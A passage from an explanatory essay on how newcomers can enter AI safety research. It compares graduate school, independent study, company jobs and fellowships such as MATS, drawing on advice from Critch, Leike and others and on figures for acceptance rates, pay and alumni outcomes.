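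Amodei had suggested that people test whether research suited them by implementing the models in recent papers, to see how quickly they could do it and whether they enjoyed it. Leike disagreed, giving more weight to having ideas, explaining them clearly and being unable to stop thinking about unanswered questions. At DeepMind, research engineers did much of the implementation, which left researchers more time for ideas. Leike also recommended reading papers critically, asking what was good about each one, what its authors should have done better and how to extend it. Students could then find the weaknesses in their own work the same way.

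Like Critch, Leike wanted people to build their skills first. He suggested switching to safety when they felt confident in those skills, perhaps late in a PhD or after it. He thought many people were in too much of a hurry to switch and worried too much about doing capabilities research in the meantime. But he also said that anyone who could do machine learning research already had all the skills safety research required. Critch wanted them to have a personal understanding of safety as well, without which a skilled researcher could easily spend years on the equivalent of tree roots.

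The advice to publish early can still fit with Critch's first step if the student treats the paper as practice and as proof of ability. *Advice for entering AI safety research* similarly notes that a project need not involve safety to provide valuable experience. It also recommends reading a great deal about one topic and eventually writing a survey paper, which reviews the existing research. A survey suits Critch's approach well because the student learns a subject thoroughly and produces a paper without having to claim a discovery.

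Short AI timelines make it riskier to put off contributing. Gleave and colleagues allowed five years for becoming a research lead. If AI takes over the research within that time, someone who spends all of it learning will never contribute. A student who expects this could look for small contributions they can already make, while being honest that most of their work is still training.

### What to learn when AI writes the code

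AI now writes much of the code in machine learning research, but a student who cannot follow the code may not notice that an experiment has tested the wrong thing. *AGI safety career advice* recommends that even theoretically minded people learn to code and work with neural networks regularly. It tells beginners to assume that conceptual research is useless until it leads to code or a theorem, and advises anyone working without a mentor to choose research with fast feedback. Fast feedback helps for much the same reasons whether a person or an AI writes the code.

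A beginner who has an AI system to do the programming is in much the same position as Leike's colleagues at DeepMind, who could leave implementation to research engineers. That makes Leike's other skills useful much earlier in a career, especially reading critically and judging which questions are worth pursuing. Amodei's test has become less informative, because a student can now replicate a paper quickly without doing much of the work. For the same reason, a publication is probably weaker evidence of a student's ability than it was in 2018. Explaining the work in person may count for more, and Critch already recommended teaching and seminars as practice for that in *Deliberate Grad School*.

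Critch's first step also suggests how a beginner should use AI tools. If an early project is valuable for what the student learns from it, a project that an AI system completes for them is worth very little, even if the results are good. Having the system explain a proof, criticise an experiment or set exercises would be much more useful. AI-written code also makes it easier to start more projects than one person can properly understand. *How to do a PhD in AI safety* lists taking on too many projects and neglecting long-term development among the common mistakes of doctoral students.

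## Should a newcomer work in a university, independently or at a company?

Critch advised junior researchers to go to graduate school, but he gave different advice to people who already had jobs and savings. Raemon (2018) reported this second piece of advice in *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, after several conversations with him. The post probably appeared on LessWrong in January 2018, and another post linked to it on the 31st of that month.

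### Quitting a job to think

Raemon asked Critch what he would tell people who wanted to donate to AI safety. Critch answered, roughly, that anyone with three years of living costs saved should quit their job, study AI full time, work out what needed doing and do it. Raemon thought this sounded extreme and added conditions. The savings had to pay for a comfortable life. The studying might take only six months to two years, and the rest of the money was there to prevent worry. The advice suited people who could direct their own learning and had no equally important plans under way.

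The post opens with Raemon's own forecast that human-level AI was plausible within ten years and quite possible within twenty, and closes with Raemon's warning to pace oneself for a marathon. The career advice in between is Critch's, as is the view that there might be only ten years left. But Raemon paraphrased this part in the first person, as if Critch were speaking, and expected Critch to be too busy to clarify it, so it is weaker evidence than Critch's own essays.

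In Raemon's paraphrase, Critch had more urgent projects than he could finish and almost nobody to hand them to. Some people understood the technical theory but not the politics between organisations, while others understood the politics but hadn't kept up with the technology. He doubted that anyone could learn both in their spare time, because scattered half-hours can't replace a four-hour block or a whole week on one problem. He suggested building up to these longer stretches, for example by spending half an hour deciding whether a question deserved four hours.

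This is largely compatible with his support for graduate school. He told current students to take advantage of already having lives set up for thinking. A funded doctoral student has time to think without drawing on savings, as an employee who quit would have to do. Quitting a job was also meant to serve a different purpose, which was to learn enough about AI to choose something useful to do, possibly running a project. Raemon added a note that the goal was not to become an AI researcher.

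Critch wanted major donors to support people without savings, but thought they could do so only a few times. It was hard to judge who deserved two or three years' pay, and once word got around, people would seek the money whether or not they were any good. People who spend their own savings avoid that problem because they take the risk themselves. But relying on savings mostly limits this route to people who have earned well, which usually excludes new graduates.

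A software developer in the American Bible Belt commented on the post that they liked studying alone but feared getting lost in reading lists for years, and had nobody to discuss plans with. Matthew Graves, who handled much of MIRI's recruiting, advised finding an interesting open problem, learning whatever it required, and contacting people too early rather than too late. Another commenter saw the opposite danger in Berkeley, where people's self-esteem could come to depend on being seen to work on AI risk, and recommended keeping some distance. Critch wrote plans in shared documents and asked two to four people with different outlooks to criticise them. This is a reasonable compromise, and someone in a remote town can do it too.

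### What Critch thought universities lacked

Critch's 2015 essay praised the freedom of graduate students. Two years later he founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) to address a problem at universities, which often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* explained this problem in July 2017. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, recommended $403,890 for BERI to hire contractors and part-time staff to assist CHAI. BERI had already built web pages and coordinated events for the centre, and might go on to hire research engineers, software developers or illustrators. It also began making grants that year, including some for computing, according to *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

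Critch seems to have thought that a university group could keep its professors, students and academic freedom while a charity outside it did the hiring and paperwork. Donors supported this arrangement, and by July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. A prospective student would benefit from asking who does the engineering in a research group, because without hired help the students probably do it.

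### Six weeks instead of six years

Two engineers, Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson, made the best early argument for skipping the PhD in *PhD or programming?*, an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018). Ziegler had dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford. Olsson had found her computational neuroscience PhD solitary and slow, and had left with a master's degree. She had joined OpenAI as a software engineer and then moved to Google Brain.

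Ziegler spent six weeks preparing for his OpenAI interview. He took a list of 50 important papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, and read one or two a day. He picked a handful to reproduce, and sometimes spent 12 hours a day programming and debugging until his versions worked. He learned any statistics or linear algebra he needed along the way. OpenAI hired him and MIRI also made him an offer, though he hadn't finished his PhD, which might have taken six years.

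Both engineers expected others could do the same. But Ziegler already had a computer science degree from MIT and Stanford had admitted him, so the six weeks came on top of years of training. Wiblin and Harris did not report how many people had prepared just as hard and been turned down. Ziegler's job also differed from the one a PhD prepares people for. He built and tested prototypes of other researchers' ideas, whereas Gleave and colleagues recommended doctorates mainly to people who wanted to come up with their own.

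The argument is strong because someone who prepares for six weeks and gets no offer has lost only those six weeks, has learned a good deal, and can still apply for a PhD. But Olsson warned that "AI safety" covers very different kinds of work, so people need to decide which kind they think matters before they start practising. Six weeks of reinforcement learning, for example, would have been poor preparation for MIRI's work on decision theory.

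### Fellowships

Most newcomers in 2018 had no equivalent of Ziegler's interview to aim for, but volunteers were starting to fill the gap. In the comments on Raemon's post, the organisers of AI Safety Camp invited applications for a camp that April, where groups that had worked together online would spend two weeks in Gran Canaria drafting papers. Most of the organisers had published little on AI safety themselves, but they wanted to make better use of the few experts who could train anyone.

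Research fellowships have since become a separate route. The best known is MATS, based in Berkeley and London, which had 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. That cohort was larger than Wiblin's 2017 estimate of the whole field. MATS's *Andrew Critch* lists Critch as a mentor but does not give a year.

The MATS cohort that starts in January 2027 lasts 12 weeks. MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and gives those on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing. Each fellow has a mentor and a research manager. Afterwards fellows can apply for a 6 to 12 month extension at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of applicants get it. The extension is one of the clearer sources of funding for early independent research. It also avoids the problem Critch saw for donors, because a mentor has already watched the person work.

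AI safety fellowships are hard to get into. In May, MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for its summer cohort, an acceptance rate of about 5%. Three cohorts earlier it had received 878 applications, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. Another fellowship noted in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* that rates below 5% are common in the field. If ten programmes each picked 5% of applicants at random, someone who applied to all ten would have a 40% chance of at least one offer. Selection is not random, so the chance is higher for strong applicants and lower for weak ones.

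Selectors also make mistakes. Over three cohorts, MATS found that scores on an online coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of the people admitted. The whole application explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in those ratings, depending on the cohort. The test scores and ratings were weakly related partly because mentors only rated people who got in, whose scores were probably fairly similar. Even so, a rejection is weak evidence that someone would make a poor researcher.

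The experience yeedrag (2025) describes in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* supports the same point. yeedrag spent 22 hours on a MATS application and didn't get an offer. SPAR, a remote part-time programme, also sent a rejection, but this turned out to be a misunderstanding after two mentors who had wanted to work with yeedrag asked what had happened. SPAR accepted about 18% of applicants in that round. According to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, it can take about 300 people at a time partly because it pays no stipend. It therefore suits students and people with jobs better than someone who needs an income.

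According to the same post, more and more MATS mentors care mainly about whether fellows can carry out research, and less about what they know about AI safety strategy. The writer approves of this. Critch might not, since he wanted beginners to understand for themselves how their work could help. A fellow who joins a mentor's project can publish a good paper in three months without having to work out how it could help.

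### Where fellows go next

MATS reports that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 current fellows and alumni of nine fellowships and judged that about 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay decided by eye what counted as AI safety work, and could find only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. About 11% had done another fellowship, so for some people one fellowship was not enough to get a job.

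Some alumni end up in capabilities research, which is relevant to Critch's worry about people who call such work safety. Clay estimated that 4.5% were at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. In 2024 MATS listed three alumni who described their work as capabilities research rather than safety. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

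None of these figures measures how much difference a fellowship makes. A programme that picks 120 people out of 2,200 would have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing. Alumni who answer surveys are also more successful than average, and MATS treats the results of its 2025 survey as an upper bound on the programme's effect. It would be more informative to follow the 63 or so people on the summer 2026 waiting list and compare them with the fellows who only just got in.

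### What companies ask for

Anthropic requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, but not a PhD, for research on its alignment science team. It advertised the job at $350,000 to $500,000 a year in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026). But it also wants significant engineering experience and some experience of empirical AI research, so a beginner would not usually qualify. Formal requirements can be stricter for capabilities work. Anthropic has asked for a master's or PhD for a job that includes work on model architecture and training.

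About half of Anthropic's technical staff have PhDs, and about half had no machine learning experience before they joined, according to the company's *Shape how AI meets the world*. The company presents this as a sign that credentials don't matter much. But PhDs are far more common there than among programmers in general, so a PhD may well help, either through what people learn or because people who are good at doctoral work also tend to be good at the job. The company advises applicants without a PhD to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their CV.

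A company's own fellowship is the more realistic way in for many newcomers. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's four-month programme since early 2025. Anthropic says that over 65% of fellows have published work from it and over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company full time. Applicants don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or publications. Fellows receive $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

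A company fellowship usually gives less access to internal systems than a job does. Anthropic's fellows mostly use openly available models and public interfaces, much as a university student would. OpenAI (2026) offers fellows a stipend, mentors and credits for its models, but no access to its internal systems. People who need to study unreleased models generally have to become employees, and then they have less say over what they study. Anthropic tells applicants that it concentrates on a few large research efforts and values them above smaller puzzles. A company's commitment to safety research can also change. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI announced its fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams.

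### Choosing between them

| | University | Independent | Company job | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Years with one adviser, of very uneven quality | Whatever the person can arrange | Senior colleagues on the same project | A mentor for three or four months |
| Income | Modest, but usually lasts for years | Savings or a grant | Very high | Good, but short |
| Credential | A doctorate | Published work only | The job itself | A reference and often a paper |
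| Choice of topic | Depends on the adviser and the funding | Complete | Set largely by the company | Chosen from mentors' projects |
| Colleagues | Students and experts in many fields | Few, unless sought out | Many, with similar priorities | A cohort of other newcomers |
| Computing power | Often scarce | Usually very little | The most | Enough for substantial experiments |
| Leading models | Public versions | Public versions | Unreleased ones too | Mostly public versions |

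The last two rows matter mainly for experiments on large models, where the difference is considerable. Open Philanthropy once gave $30,000 over three years through BERI to support a university alignment group led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell. A single MATS fellow can now spend more than that on computing in 12 weeks, though the university group presumably had other funding.

The main argument against starting out alone is that beginners need supervision more than anyone else. Thomas Larsen, an alumnus quoted in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, estimated that he learned more than three times as fast at MATS as he would have by himself. He said he would otherwise have been studying a difficult mathematical theory because he liked the mathematics, with no view of his own about which parts of alignment were important. This is a testimonial on a recruitment page, but the mistake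 he describes is easy to make alone. Independent work makes more sense for a few months, if the newcomer has a definite question and people who have agreed to read the results, or later, once they already know how to do research.

The MATS Residency, which opened for applications in August 2026, now also offers some support for that later stage, funding up to 30 experienced researchers a year for 6 to 24 months. One of its tracks is a two-year staff position for people who want an alternative to a PhD or postdoc. Applicants are expected to have a substantial body of work, so a beginner would have to build one elsewhere first.

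People can also take these routes one after another. Johannes Treutlein did MATS in 2022, started a PhD at CHAI and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. A newcomer who can apply to doctoral programmes and fellowships in the same winter has little reason to choose between them before the offers arrive. For someone with several offers, the prospective supervisor is probably a better basis for choosing than the type of institution. Someone with no offers can stay in a job or degree course and try a part-time programme such as SPAR, which means giving up far less than quitting to study alone.
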